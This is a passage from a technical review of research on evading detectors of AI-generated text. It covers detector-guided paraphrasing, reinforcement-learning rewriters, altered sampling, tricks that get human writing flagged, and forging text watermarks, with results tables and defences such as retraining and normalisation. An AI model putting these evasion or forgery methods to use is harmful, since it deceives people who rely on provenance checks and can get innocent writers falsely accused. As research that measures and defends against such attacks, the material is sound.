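The defence cut evasion to below 20% on news and below 10% on the other datasets, except for GradEscape's own rewrites of research abstracts. But it also made the detector flag more human texts:

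| Texts | Human texts flagged before | Human texts flagged after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 14.8% | 64.3% | 91.7% | 60.9% |
| Answers | 0.6% | 10.0% | 99.5% | 94.4% |
| Abstracts | 1.2% | 1.8% | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| Wikipedia | 3.4% | 10.4% | 98.3% | 94.2% |

Few news texts evaded the detector, partly because it flagged most news texts, whether human or generated. It wrongly flagged about one in ten human-written answers and Wikipedia introductions. It wrongly flagged few human texts only on abstracts, where GradEscape still evaded it more often.

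The alternative defenses had problems too. Retraining the detector on 200 of one evader's news articles cut that evader's success rate to 11%, but a second evader, trained the same way, still succeeded 71% of the time. Averaging the scores of three detectors only halved the evasion rate on ChatGPT's answers.

In October 2026, Shill and Nandi tested what happens when texts are paraphrased before Fast-DetectGPT scores them. They made five paraphrases of each of 100 human and 100 machine texts and scored only the paraphrases. The AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81. When DIPPER had already rewritten the machine texts, it fell from 0.96 to 0.77.

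The most important difference is that Meng and colleagues retrained their detector on paraphrased text. A trained detector can learn new features, such as what a text includes and how it is organised. Fast-DetectGPT always measures how probable the chosen words are, and a paraphraser replaces many of those words. In Shill and Nandi's test, paraphrasing lowered the average score of machine texts from 4.56 to −0.50 and of human texts from −0.24 to −1.68, which shrank the gap from 4.80 to 1.18. The average machine text then scored lower than the average human text had before paraphrasing, so the old threshold would have missed most machine texts.

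The attacks also differed. Meng and colleagues defended against several attacks, some of which had fooled the detector most of the time. Shill and Nandi used a DIPPER rewrite that hadn't lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC, so there was no drop for the defence to reverse.

Even after retraining, the detector was only 60.9% accurate on paraphrased news, because paraphrasing removes evidence of who wrote a text along with the attacker's edits. The defence can help only where enough of that evidence survives, as it did in the research abstracts.

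## 2025 and 2026: rewriting models trained to pass detectors

GradEscape trained its rewriting model with gradients from the detector or a copy of it. Most rewriting attacks from 2025 and 2026 use only a detector's scores. Some use the scores to steer a language model while it rewrites a text, and others use them to train a model that can rewrite any text.

Most of these attacks pursue some version of one objective. Let x be a machine text, y the rewrite, D(y) the detector's estimate of the probability that a machine wrote y, and θ the parameters of the rewriting model:

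$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[(1 - D(y)) + w\,\text{Sim}(x, y)\right]$$

The first term rewards evasion. The second rewards similarity of meaning, and the weight w sets how much that counts.

### Choosing each word with a detector's score

Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, train nothing. They tell Llama 3, in its version with 8 billion parameters, to paraphrase a text, and use a detector to choose the tokens:

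1. The paraphraser proposes up to 50 likely next tokens.
2. The attacker adds each of them in turn to the rewrite so far and scores the result with the detector.
3. The attacker keeps the token with the lowest score and repeats the process until the rewrite is complete.

The detector isn't given the original text, so only the paraphraser's list of candidates keeps the rewrite close to the original meaning. A 300-token rewrite can also require up to 15,000 detector scores, which would cost about $75 at Sapling's price for short texts. The attacker therefore relies on a surrogate detector.

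The table shows the percentage of machine texts caught at 1% FPR when OpenAI's larger RoBERTa detector guided the rewriting. MAGE is a trained detector released with the dataset of the same name, which supplied the texts for the first six rows. The last two rows use watermarked texts. One watermarking scheme draws a new green list at every position, and the other keeps the same list throughout.

| Detector | No attack | Plain paraphrase | Adversarial paraphrase |
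|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, large (the guide) | 16.3 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| RoBERTa, base | 18.2 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| MAGE | 76.8 | 61.6 | 14.2 |
| RADAR | 12.4 | 14.0 | 4.4 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3 | 32.6 | 0.3 |
| GLTR | 17.4 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| Watermark, changing list | 100.0 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Watermark, fixed list | 99.9 | 60.9 | 29.4 |

Cheng and colleagues summarise this as an average drop of 88%. That figure is relative, and five of the eight detectors caught less than a third of the machine texts even before the attack. The result on MAGE is more impressive, because MAGE worked well before the attack and was not used to guide it. Plain paraphrasing caused most of the drop in watermark detection.

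The attack transferred no matter which of four trained detectors guided it, with average drops of 81% to 88%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that good detectors all converge on the same model of human writing, so text that fits one detector's model also fits the others'. A simpler explanation for the likelihood detectors is that the adversarial paraphrases had an average perplexity of 14.3, close to the 15.0 of human text, while plain paraphrases had 9.3.

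### Evasion as a reward

Reinforcement learning uses the detector's scores to train the rewriting model. The model tries out rewrites, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earned higher rewards. *AuthorMist* used this method against detectors in 2025. *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) extended it to two detectors at once, OpenAI's RoBERTa detector and Fast-DetectGPT.

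Their rewriter is a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. During training, it writes eight versions of each of 10,000 machine-generated texts. Training makes the versions with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable, while a penalty limits how far the model drifts from its original state. Once trained, the rewriter produces one version of a text without using a detector.

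The table shows the percentage of 14,656 machine texts from MAGE that detectors caught at a 1% false positive rate. StealthRL's training did not use Binoculars or the MAGE detector. The AuthorMist column comes from a rerun that used RoBERTa for the reward. The last comparison is a weaker version of Adversarial Paraphrasing that uses RoBERTa to choose the best of four finished paraphrases.

| Detector | No attack | Plain paraphrase | AuthorMist | Best of four | StealthRL |
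|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 20.3 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 38.8 | 14.8 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 0.2 |
| Binoculars | 36.7 | 15.8 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| MAGE | 84.3 | 72.0 | 65.1 | 66.6 | 8.9 |
| Average | 45.0 | 28.4 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 2.4 |

Two further runs with different random seeds gave almost the same averages. Ranganath and Ramesh also report a success rate of 97.6%, but they count every text that goes undetected as a success. By that measure, unaltered machine text has a success rate of 55%.

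StealthRL overshot on the likelihood detectors, as RAFT had. The AUROC of Binoculars fell from 0.71 to 0.06, meaning it scored the rewrites as more human than nearly all the human texts. The rewrites had a GPT-2 perplexity of 149, about the same as text full of homoglyphs, compared with 27 for the originals. A defender could separate these rewrites from human text with an AUROC of about 0.94 by reversing the Binoculars score, but a detector that flagged every unusual text would also wrongly flag some people who write unusually.

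The rewrites also lost much of the original meaning. A separate model estimated the probability that each original implied its rewrite, and the reverse. The lower of the two averaged 0.97 for plain paraphrases, 0.83 for AuthorMist and 0.32 for StealthRL. GPT-5 nano rated similarity at 4.1 out of 5 for plain paraphrases and 2.6 for StealthRL.

A model trained against a single detector can also learn to evade that detector but do less well against others. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* describes a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that two researchers trained to write new text, rewarding it for evasion but not for quality. As a surrogate for the contest's unknown detectors, they used a RoBERTa version of a leading detector from the previous year's competition. Given up to ten tries per prompt, the model passed the surrogate on 65 of 66 prompts, compared with 1 before training. With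 one try, it passed on 39. In the official contest, the team's two entries came only sixth and seventh.

The best version of that model wrote 374 words on average instead of 551, with a smaller vocabulary and more repeated phrases. Without the penalty for drifting from the original model, full training produced strings of repeated tokens.

### Why a combined reward gives up meaning

The weight w in the objective determines how training trades meaning against evasion, but it doesn't set a minimum for either. With w at 0.1, a rewrite whose similarity to the original falls by 0.3 incurs a penalty of 0.03, so training favours it whenever it lowers the detector's estimate by more than three percentage points.

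StealthRL gave similarity a weight of 0.1, but its reward favored evasion even more than that weight suggests. Ranganath and Ramesh rescaled the evasion term so that an improvement of one standard deviation added a full point. On the similarity measure used in training, plain paraphrases scored 0.974 and StealthRL's rewrites scored 0.901. That difference lowered the reward by about 0.007 points, less than a hundredth of what a typical improvement in evasion could add.

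Raising the weight helps less than one might expect, as Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, found when they trained the same rewriter with several weights. Their own method, DEPO, sets a minimum for similarity and maximises evasion above it:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}[1 - D(y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{Sim}(x, y)] \geq \tau$$

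DEPO still combines the two goals during training, but it adjusts the weight on meaning after each batch. If the batch's average similarity falls below a threshold τ of 0.85, that weight rises for the next update. If the average is above τ, the weight falls, and training puts relatively more weight on evasion. DEPO measures similarity with BERTScore, which matches the words of the two texts by their meaning in context.

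The table shows the results against the MAGE detector, which also supplied the reward. Evasion rates are in percent.

| Rewriter | Similarity | Evaded at default threshold | Evaded at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.7 | 7.8 |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.854 | 3.0 | 27.6 |
| Trained for evasion only | 0.798 | 89.5 | 99.5 |
| Weight of 0.1 on meaning | 0.805 | 91.3 | 99.4 |
| Weight of 0.3 | 0.834 | 76.8 | 95.3 |
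| Weight of 0.5 | 0.837 | 34.7 | 66.8 |
| Trained for meaning only | 0.993 | 0.8 | 8.1 |
| DEPO | 0.857 | 72.5 | 95.7 |

Increasing the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 more than halved evasion at the default threshold but raised similarity by only 0.003. An attacker who wanted a similarity of 0.85 would have had to find the right weight by trial and error. DEPO reached that similarity directly and evaded the detector about as often as the rewriter with a weight of 0.3.

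The minimum applies to the average over many texts, so a single rewrite can fall well below it. BERTScore is also imperfect, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In a long passage, one wrong number would barely change the score.

DEPO learned mainly the weaknesses of the detector it trained on. When the researchers trained a second rewriter with RADAR as the reward, it succeeded against RADAR on 95% of texts from the RAID benchmark, compared with 65% for the first rewriter. Against MAGE, the second succeeded only 19% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

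### Learning from pairs of texts

Reinforcement learning gives a model a score for each rewrite but never shows it a good one. MASH, the attack for which Gu and colleagues retested GradEscape, supplies examples. Few collections contain machine texts with faithful human rewrites, but the reverse is easy to make, because a language model can rewrite any human text. MASH works in four stages:

1. The attacker collects texts that the detector labels human, has a language model rewrite them, and keeps the pairs in which the detector flags the rewrite.
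2. BART, the small model that GradEscape also used, learns to turn each machine version back into the human original.
3. The attacker collects BART's failures, the outputs that the detector still flags, and trains BART to prefer the human original to each of them.
4. When BART rewrites a new text, a larger model polishes the result sentence by sentence, starting with the least predictable. The attacker keeps a change only if the detector still labels the text human.

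MASH succeeded on 92% of texts on average across six datasets and five detectors, 24 percentage points more than the strongest of eleven earlier attacks. The three open detectors were a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, a hardened variant called SCRN, and Binoculars. The other two were the commercial services Writer and Scribbr, against which MASH averaged 89%. It did worst on Reuters news, with 66% against Writer and 59% against Scribbr.

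MASH evaded detectors but altered some of the content. On science and engineering texts, it got past Writer 99% of the time and Scribbr every time, but its BERTScore was only 0.78, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on the other datasets. The training pairs may even teach the model to invent details. If the language model in the first stage drops a detail, the second stage rewards BART for restoring it even though it is missing from BART's input.

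Gu and colleagues list MASH as needing no detector queries per text, but they don't count its fourth stage, which queries the detector after each proposed change. An attacker can skip this stage and accept rougher prose.

MASH's rewriters trained against the two RoBERTa-based detectors also fooled Binoculars, but those trained against Binoculars didn't fool the RoBERTa detectors. Text that passes a trained detector apparently also has less predictable wording, but less predictable wording alone isn't enough to pass one.

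Retraining the detectors on MASH's output cut the attack's success rate from 92% to almost zero, but it also lowered the detectors' accuracy on unattacked texts by 18.7% on average.

### Changing only how the generator samples

Zhou, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *EASE*, use no detector at all. Their method alters the generator's sampling, as Pu and colleagues had done in 2022, but by a different amount at each token. It looks at the 20 most probable candidates and calculates their entropy h, which is low when the model is nearly certain of the next token. The strength of the change is

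$$\gamma = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{h}{\log 20}\right)$$

If one candidate has almost all the probability, γ is close to 1 and EASE raises the temperature from 1 to about 1.5. If ten candidates are equally likely, γ is 0.23 and the temperature rises only to 1.12. EASE also shifts each candidate's score up or down by a pseudorandom amount that grows with γ, which can change their order. EASE therefore pushes the generator hardest towards other candidates when one candidate has most of the probability.

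When the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model continued Wikipedia passages, the average share of continuations that five open detectors caught at 1% FPR fell from 65.5% to 33.9%. Generation took only 0.6% longer. With γ fixed at 1, the share was 36.1% at about the same perplexity, so most of the drop came from the stronger sampling itself, and adapting to the entropy contributed only about two percentage points.

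The attacker has to control the model's sampling, which users of an ordinary chat service can't do. They could rewrite the service's text using EASE with a model of their own, but in a test of this approach, the five detectors still caught about 44% of the rewritten texts on average.

Zhou and colleagues measured quality by perplexity and by word overlap with the real Wikipedia passage. Perplexity nearly doubled, and the overlap changed little. Neither measure would reveal a wrong date. Names, dates and figures are often the tokens a model predicts with the highest confidence, and EASE disturbs those tokens the most.

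### Rewriting that makes a text easier to catch

In 2023, DIPPER's rewrites made text easier for one detector to catch, and newer paraphrasers can do the same. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on MAGE texts, plain paraphrasing with Llama 3 raised the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.67 to 0.87 and that of RADAR from 0.77 to 0.88. Older models had written many of these texts, and Llama 3 made the wording smoother and more predictable, lowering perplexity from 14.9 to 9.3.

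The effect depends on the paraphraser. In Ranganath and Ramesh's tests, which also used MAGE texts, a plain paraphrase cut Fast-DetectGPT's catch rate from 39% to 15%.

Rewriting designed for evasion can make text easier to catch for a detector it wasn't built to evade. When Wang and colleagues tested StealthRL's rewriter against RADAR, which hadn't been among its targets, RADAR missed 1% of the rewrites, compared with 28% of the unaltered texts. In the EASE experiments, every paraphrasing attack, including versions of Adversarial Paraphrasing, raised the catch rate of OpenAI's larger RoBERTa detector from 53.5% to between 58% and 62%. An attacker who can't check the result against the real detector therefore risks making the text easier to detect.

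### Which detectors the attacks beat

The success rates come from a small group of detectors, most of them several years old.

| Attack | Detectors used to steer or train it | Detectors it was tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Paraphrasing | One of four open trained detectors | Six open detectors, two watermark tests |
| StealthRL | RoBERTa, Fast-DetectGPT | Those two, Binoculars, MAGE |
| DEPO | MAGE or RADAR | Those two, RoBERTa, Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT |
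| MASH | The target itself | Three open detectors, Writer, Scribbr |
| EASE | None | Thirteen open detectors |

A comparison from October 2026 shows how far these targets lag behind. *IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi et al., 2026) introduced a detector that classifies texts by who came up with their ideas, and compared it with 17 existing detectors on public benchmarks. The table gives averages in percent. The attacked texts come from eight sets of paraphrased, humanized or otherwise disguised machine text. EditLens was the strongest open detector before this study. ProseLens is a control trained on ordinary text to reproduce Pangram's verdicts.

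| Detector | Human texts flagged | Unattacked machine texts caught | Attacked machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4 | 0.3 | 97.3 | 94.9 |
| ProseLens | 0.7 | 98.9 | 90.6 |
| MELD | 8.2 | 98.2 | 83.2 |
| EditLens | 0.2 | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 23.0 | 75.3 | 67.5 |
| MAGE | 27.0 | 62.1 | 62.5 |
| Binoculars | 1.0 | 40.3 | 29.1 |
| RADAR | 17.4 | 34.7 | 40.6 |
| RoBERTa, large | 3.5 | 6.0 | 11.2 |

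The first column is needed to interpret the others. Fast-DetectGPT seems to withstand attacks better than EditLens, but at the threshold used here it also flags almost a quarter of human texts. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, a target in most of the rewriting studies, catches only 6% of undisguised machine texts, so StealthRL's near-perfect evasion of it is weak evidence that StealthRL could evade the best detectors of 2026.

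Pangram has a stake in this comparison. It gave the researchers credits for their work, and they used its verdicts as labels to train both of their detectors.

StealthRL, DEPO, Adversarial Paraphrasing and EASE were not tested against any commercial detector. MASH beat two, Writer and Scribbr, but neither was among the strongest services in the 2026 tests. GREATER's successful attack on GPTZero is still the closest to an adaptive attack on a leading service, but it edits individual words and has to start again for every text.

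Training a rewriter directly on Pangram's scores would be expensive. StealthRL trained for three rounds on 10,000 texts and scored eight rewrites of each text per round, or 240,000 rewrites in total. Scoring that many at Pangram's standard price would cost about $90,000. Training against a copy of the detector, as GradEscape does, would cost far less if the copy were good enough.

### Humanizers against Pangram

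Most people would encounter these attacks through humanizers. Jabarian and Imas included one in their 2025 audit and found that Pangram withstood it even when they capped the false positive rate at 0.5%.

Rajendhran and colleagues ran newer detectors on the 7,706 humanized texts from that audit. The table shows the percentage caught.

| Detector | Before humanizing | After | After, under 500 words | After, 500 words or more |
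|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4 | 99.8 | 94.2 | 84.9 | 99.9 |
| ProseLens | 99.7 | 64.1 | 64.5 | 63.8 |
| EditLens | 94.7 | 4.9 | 11.0 | 1.2 |

The humanizer evaded the best earlier open detector almost completely but hardly affected Pangram on long texts. ProseLens was trained on Pangram's verdicts on a million webpages and still missed more than a third of the humanized texts, so Pangram's resistance must come from something that a detector can't learn from those verdicts. One likely source is training on humanized text.

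Pangram did much worse on another set, which the average of 94.9% leaves out. Karr and colleagues had a model refine or regenerate human-written abstracts of scientific papers, then ran some of the results through a humanizer. Rajendhran and colleagues put these abstracts in a separate table because the ideas came from people. Pangram 4 labelled 3.6% of the abstracts human before humanizing and 91.0% afterwards.

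On more than a thousand abstracts, a humanizer got past Pangram, the strongest commercial detector, nine times out of ten. Nearly all of these abstracts were under 500 words, a range in which Pangram had also been weaker in the audit. But Pangram still caught 85% of the audit's short texts, so length can't be the whole explanation. The humanizer and the kind of writing probably matter too.

Results on peer reviews fell in between. Pangram detected 78.5% of 200 humanized machine-written reviews, compared with 97.8% of the unaltered ones. ProseLens detected 99% of the same 200, and EditLens detected none. A single success rate for humanizers would hide most of this variation.

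The humanized texts in these benchmarks are also fixed. The audit's texts are older than Pangram 4, so nobody can have tuned them against it, while Pangram's developers have had time to study the humanizers on the market. A rewriter trained using Pangram 4's current outputs would be a harder test.

### What rewriting does to the content

Users of a humanizer need the text to keep its facts, but automatic quality scores can miss factual changes. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, the original states that an upgrade to a cable internet standard "is only available for initial support". The adversarial paraphrase states that upgrades "are only accessible through limited channels". GPT-4o rated the paraphrase 5 out of 5, even though it makes a different claim.

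GPT-4o gave the adversarial paraphrases an average quality score of 4.48 and the plain ones 4.75. Cheng and colleagues call the difference statistically insignificant, but it would be almost three standard errors with the standard deviations they report and a hundred texts in each group.

IdeaLens offers an indirect way to check whether a humanizer changed only a text's wording, because it scores an outline of the content without using the wording. If only the wording changed, the outline and the verdict should stay nearly the same. In one benchmark of web texts and stories, IdeaLens flagged 97.9% of the machine texts before rewriting and 97.5% afterwards. On the humanized texts from Jabarian and Imas's audit, its detection rate fell from 90.3% to 57.9%. Errors in making the outlines may explain some of that drop, but it suggests that the humanizer often changed the texts' content as well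 as their wording.

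## 2026: attacks that get human writing flagged

Nearly all attacks so far are meant to get machine text past a detector. Ji and colleagues also attacked Grover to get human writing flagged as machine text, and in 2023 Sadasivan and colleagues tried the same kind of attack on watermark tests, retrieval detectors and ordinary detectors.

Retrieval, which searches the provider's store of past outputs, was the easiest detector to fool. Sadasivan and colleagues imagine a teacher who asks the model to paraphrase a student's essay. The provider stores the paraphrase, so a later search with the student's original finds a close match. The attack worked every time. Because the teacher doesn't change the essay itself, the student has no altered file to show as evidence.

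One attack on trained and likelihood detectors used whichever of 200 human-written news articles each detector rated most machine-like. Putting that article in front of the others lowered every detector's AUROC. In a shared document, one co-author could get another's writing flagged in the same way by adding a short passage.

### Human text that a model has polished

Writers can also get themselves flagged by having a language model lightly edit their prose. Shill and Nandi cite a test by Saha and Feizi (2025) in which GLTR flagged 6.8% of human texts before such editing and 40.9% afterwards.

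Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, had four small models rewrite 1,800 human texts. At a threshold that flags 1% of unaltered human text, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 30.8% of the rewrites and Binoculars 15.1%. Perrone and Romano consider these rates too low because the same detectors caught more than 90% of the texts the models wrote from scratch. But writers who had only asked a model to smooth their sentences might consider the rates too high.

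Polishing counts as an attack only if someone does it to get the writer flagged.

### Altering both kinds of text

In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, published in October 2026, Shill and Nandi point out that the usual test of an attack compares altered machine text with unaltered human text. They compare it with altered human text as well. Let H and M be the unaltered human and machine texts, $H_a$ and $M_a$ the same texts after attack a, and S the detector's score. The two measures are

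$$\text{AUROC}_1(a) = \text{AUROC}(S(H), S(M_a))$$

$$\text{AUROC}_2(a) = \text{AUROC}(S(H_a), S(M_a))$$

Creo and Pudasaini had already put homoglyphs into both human and machine texts in 2024. The DetectRL benchmark also contains altered human texts, but it compares them with unaltered machine texts and sets a new threshold for each test, which hides any rise in false positives.

Shill and Nandi ran nine open detectors on samples from RAID and DetectRL, each with 1,440 human texts and 720 machine texts. They tested eleven attacks on RAID and seven on DetectRL, for 162 pairs of detector and attack. In 39 pairs, the attack seemed to help the detector by raising the one-sided AUROC, and 31 of these gains were statistically significant. When the human texts were altered too, none of the 39 pairs showed a significant gain, and 29 of the 31 significant gains became significant losses.

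Invisible characters produced the most extreme reversals. With a detector based on plain log-likelihood, they raised the one-sided AUROC on RAID from 0.75 to nearly 1, but the two-sided AUROC was only 0.58. Shill and Nandi measured how far the attack moved each class, in units of the original gap between the average human and machine scores. Human text moved 2.3 units towards "machine" and machine text moved 1.4, so if they start at 0 and 1, they end up at 2.3 and 2.4. The altered machine text then scores far above ordinary human text but almost the same as human text altered the same way.

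The table shows what this did at a fixed threshold on RAID, in percent.

| Detector | Unaltered machine texts caught | Machine texts caught with invisible characters | Human texts flagged with invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 21 | 95 | 98 |
| Binoculars | 74 | 80 | 62 |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo | 69 | 6 | 2 |
| RADAR | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| RoBERTa (trained on HC3) | 23 | 0 | 0 |

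The same characters that make the first two detectors flag a human text would make the other three miss a machine text. An accuser therefore has to know or guess which detector will check the text.

Shill and Nandi replaced GPT-Neo in Fast-DetectGPT with a pair of larger Falcon models. The new version was slightly more accurate on unaltered text, but it flagged 99.9% of the altered human texts. They conclude that stronger detectors are easier to trick into flagging human writing. Their results don't support that as a general rule, since the log-likelihood detector was much weaker than Binoculars on unaltered text but flagged more of the altered human texts.

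### One detector, 2,000 texts

Shill and Nandi set Binoculars' threshold on half of RAID's human texts so that it would flag 1% of them. It then flagged 6 of the 720 texts in the other half, or about 0.8%. The table shows the Binoculars results as counts, scaled to 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts.

| Change to the texts | Human texts flagged | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 10 | 740 |
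| Invisible characters | 620 | 800 |
| Synonyms | at most 3 | 300 |
| One DIPPER rewrite | 140 | 680 |

When the texts are unaltered, about 1 in 75 of the flagged texts is human. When all 2,000 contain invisible characters, Binoculars flags 1,420 of them, and 44% of those are human. A study that altered only the machine texts would report that detection improved from 74% to 80%.

Replacing words with synonyms has the opposite effect, making both human and machine text look more human. It moves machine text more than twice as far, because machine text contains more highly predictable words to replace. Synonyms can therefore help machine text evade detection, but they are almost useless for getting human writing flagged.

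Shill and Nandi argue that human text often changes before a detector reads it, through grammar correction, formatting or stray invisible characters. But they inserted so many invisible characters that no three original characters remained side by side, which takes far more than the few that might be copied from a webpage. The 62% figure therefore measures the effect of deliberate tampering rather than ordinary use.

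Machine translation is a more realistic danger. RADAR flagged 37% of human texts from DetectRL after they were translated into another language and back. The same round-trip translation raised its one-sided AUROC from 0.92 to 0.96 but lowered its two-sided AUROC to 0.55. RADAR also flagged 61% of human texts that were cut to 50 words, without any translation.

These results come from English texts collected in 2024 and from open detectors, several of which are weak by 2026 standards. They don't show how often Pangram or GPTZero would flag altered human text. Shill and Nandi also found that in two ready-made parts of DetectRL, a third of the texts labelled human were written by a machine. A detector that correctly flagged those texts could appear to be flagging human writing.

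### DIPPER after three years

In 2023, DetectGPT missed nearly all GPT-2 text that DIPPER had paraphrased. In Shill and Nandi's test on RAID, one rewrite raised the AUROC of five of the nine detectors. All nine caught fewer machine texts at the strict threshold, but six kept at least two-thirds of their detections. The older methods lost more, as did Lastde, a likelihood detector from 2025 whose detection rate fell from 41% to 18%.

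DIPPER can raise a detector's AUROC while lowering its detection rate at a strict threshold, because it makes the scores of machine texts more uniform. Some texts that had looked human take on DIPPER's style and score higher, while some of the most obvious machine texts score lower. The AUROC of Binoculars rose from 0.85 to 0.94 in this way, although it caught slightly fewer texts at the strict threshold.

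On DetectRL, five of the nine detectors caught more texts after a single pass of DIPPER than before. One pass therefore no longer reliably evades most of these detectors, although rewriters trained for evasion still do.

### What cleaning the text can undo

Normalisation converts a text to a standard form before the detector scores it. Shill and Nandi deleted invisible characters, used a short table to change look-alike letters back to ordinary ones, and converted other unusual characters to their standard versions. They did not change the detectors or thresholds.

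| Attack on RAID | Detection after cleaning, as a share of detection on unaltered text |
|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 100% |
| Homoglyphs | 86–104% |
| Extra spaces, if the program also merges repeated spaces | 90–100% |

Cleaning also reduced false accusations by the log-likelihood detector, which flagged 98% of human texts with invisible characters before cleaning and 1% afterward. Anyone investigating an accusation can therefore run the detector before and after removing any invisible characters, and a change in the verdict is evidence of tampering.

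Homoglyphs are harder to undo because the program needs a table of which letter each one replaces. The short table has 47 entries and covers nearly all the substitutions in RAID's attack, but it reversed only 62% of those in DetectRL. A standard list with 1,861 entries reversed 98%, but it also altered legitimate characters. It changed 15% of RAID's unaltered texts, compared with 3% for the short table, and made four of the nine detectors flag more unaltered human texts. An attacker who knows the table can look for characters it omits.

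Cleaning doesn't remove synonyms because they are ordinary words. Shill and Nandi measured each text's similarity to its original by the three-character sequences the two shared. The similarity was 0.69 before and after cleaning for synonyms, whereas cleaning raised it from 0 to 0.999 for invisible characters.

### Learning a watermark by counting

A forged watermark is more incriminating than a high detector score because it seems to identify the model that wrote the text. The green lists are secret, but in the best-known scheme each list depends only on the preceding token, so an attacker can infer the lists by counting which tokens follow which.

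Suppose "report" follows "the" 4% of the time in ordinary text. A typical watermark setting multiplies the odds of green words by about 7.4. If green words would otherwise have half the probability, "report" will follow "the" about 7% of the time when it is green and about 1% when it is red. In 1,000 examples of "the", the attacker would count about 70 uses of "report" or about 10, and so learn its colour. Repeating this for other pairs of words reveals enough of the lists to write new text full of green words.

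Sadasivan and colleagues did this in 2023 for 181 common words, using a million queries to the generating model. They built a tool that suggested green words to a human writer. Text written with the tool lowered the watermark test's AUROC from 0.998 to 0.013, which means the test nearly always rated the forgeries as more watermarked than the model's real output.

Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, needed far less material. They got 81% of their forgeries accepted under the same kind of scheme by counting words in 200 watermarked texts. They also tried two stronger methods that learn from 5,000 to 12,000 texts, and none of the three methods uses the detector. The table gives the best forging method's success rate on text from OPT-1.3B, a small language model, and the share of the watermark's signal that the most damaging edit removed.

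| Watermark | What determines the preferred words | Forgeries accepted | Signal lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Nothing, the list is fixed | 100% | 15% |
| Green list | One preceding token | 94% | 37% |
| SIR | Meaning of the preceding text | 87% | 25% |
| KeyedLex | Grammar of the previous sentence | 33% | 53% |
| SynthID | Several preceding tokens | 6% | 66% |
| Green list | Several preceding tokens | 5% | 93% |

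The detectors' thresholds allowed 5% false positives, so the forgers achieved practically nothing in the last two rows. A given sequence of several tokens rarely occurs twice, so the attacker has too few repeats to count. Deriving the key from several preceding tokens also makes the watermark fragile, because changing one word alters the key for the words after it. A stable list survives paraphrasing, but an attacker has many chances to learn it.

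KeyedLex, the researchers' own compromise, switches between four secret lists based on the grammar of the previous sentence, and its detector tries all four on every sentence. With a larger generating model, Mistral-7B, forgers still succeeded 56% of the time.

Forged text can pass a watermark detector and still be poorly written. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier method called DE-MARK on green-list watermarks. The detectors accepted 98% to 100% of its forgeries, but only 47% to 64% were both accepted and good enough to pass an automatic quality check. DE-MARK also needs the model's token scores, which many services don't reveal. *RLSpoofer* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning on pairs of human texts and watermarked rewrites, and needs no access to the detector.

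The simplest forgery requires no learning. An attacker changes a few words in a genuine watermarked text, so that "found no evidence of fraud" becomes "found evidence of fraud". If each token's key depends on the four tokens before it, one changed word affects at most five positions, which is 2.5% of a 200-token text. Any watermark that survives light editing is vulnerable to this attack, including those that resisted every forger in the table.

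### What a public detector would give away

Providers keep watermark detectors private partly because an attacker could use the detector's answers to improve a forgery. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) measured how much those answers help. They edited human texts to add a watermark, using two watermarking schemes and two editing methods.

| What the detector reveals | Forgeries accepted |
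|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0–0.4% |
| Yes or no | 0.1–1.1% |
| A score for every token | 1.3–78.6% |

A precise score for the whole text gives an attacker almost as much information as a score for every token, because the attacker can work out what each word contributed by removing it and seeing how much the score changes.

Milis and colleagues propose to publish half of the watermark. The model uses one of two keys for each token, chosen at random. Anyone can run a detector for the first key, while the provider keeps the second. In genuine text, both keys leave about equally strong signals. A forger can raise only the public one, so the provider checks the difference

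$$T = S_{\text{pub}} - S_{\text{priv}}$$

where each S adds up the scores of all tokens under that key. To decide whether T is suspiciously large, the provider randomly swaps the two scores at each position many times and counts how often chance alone produces a gap as big. The strongest forgery fooled the public detector on almost every text, but this test caught most of the forgeries. It wouldn't help against someone who edits a few words of a genuine text, because such edits disturb both keys alike.

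### Which providers watermark text

Forgery became a practical concern in August 2026, when the EU's AI Act began requiring providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable way.

Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide. Its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the watermark as a version of Google's SynthID-Text. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 supported models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Changing the sampling settings can make the watermark unreliable on six older ones. So far, only approved organisations, such as regulators, researchers and schools, can use the detector.

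OpenAI set out its plans in October in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Under these plans, researchers get access to the detector first. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that the watermark covers text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, and that companies using OpenAI's models through the API can opt in.

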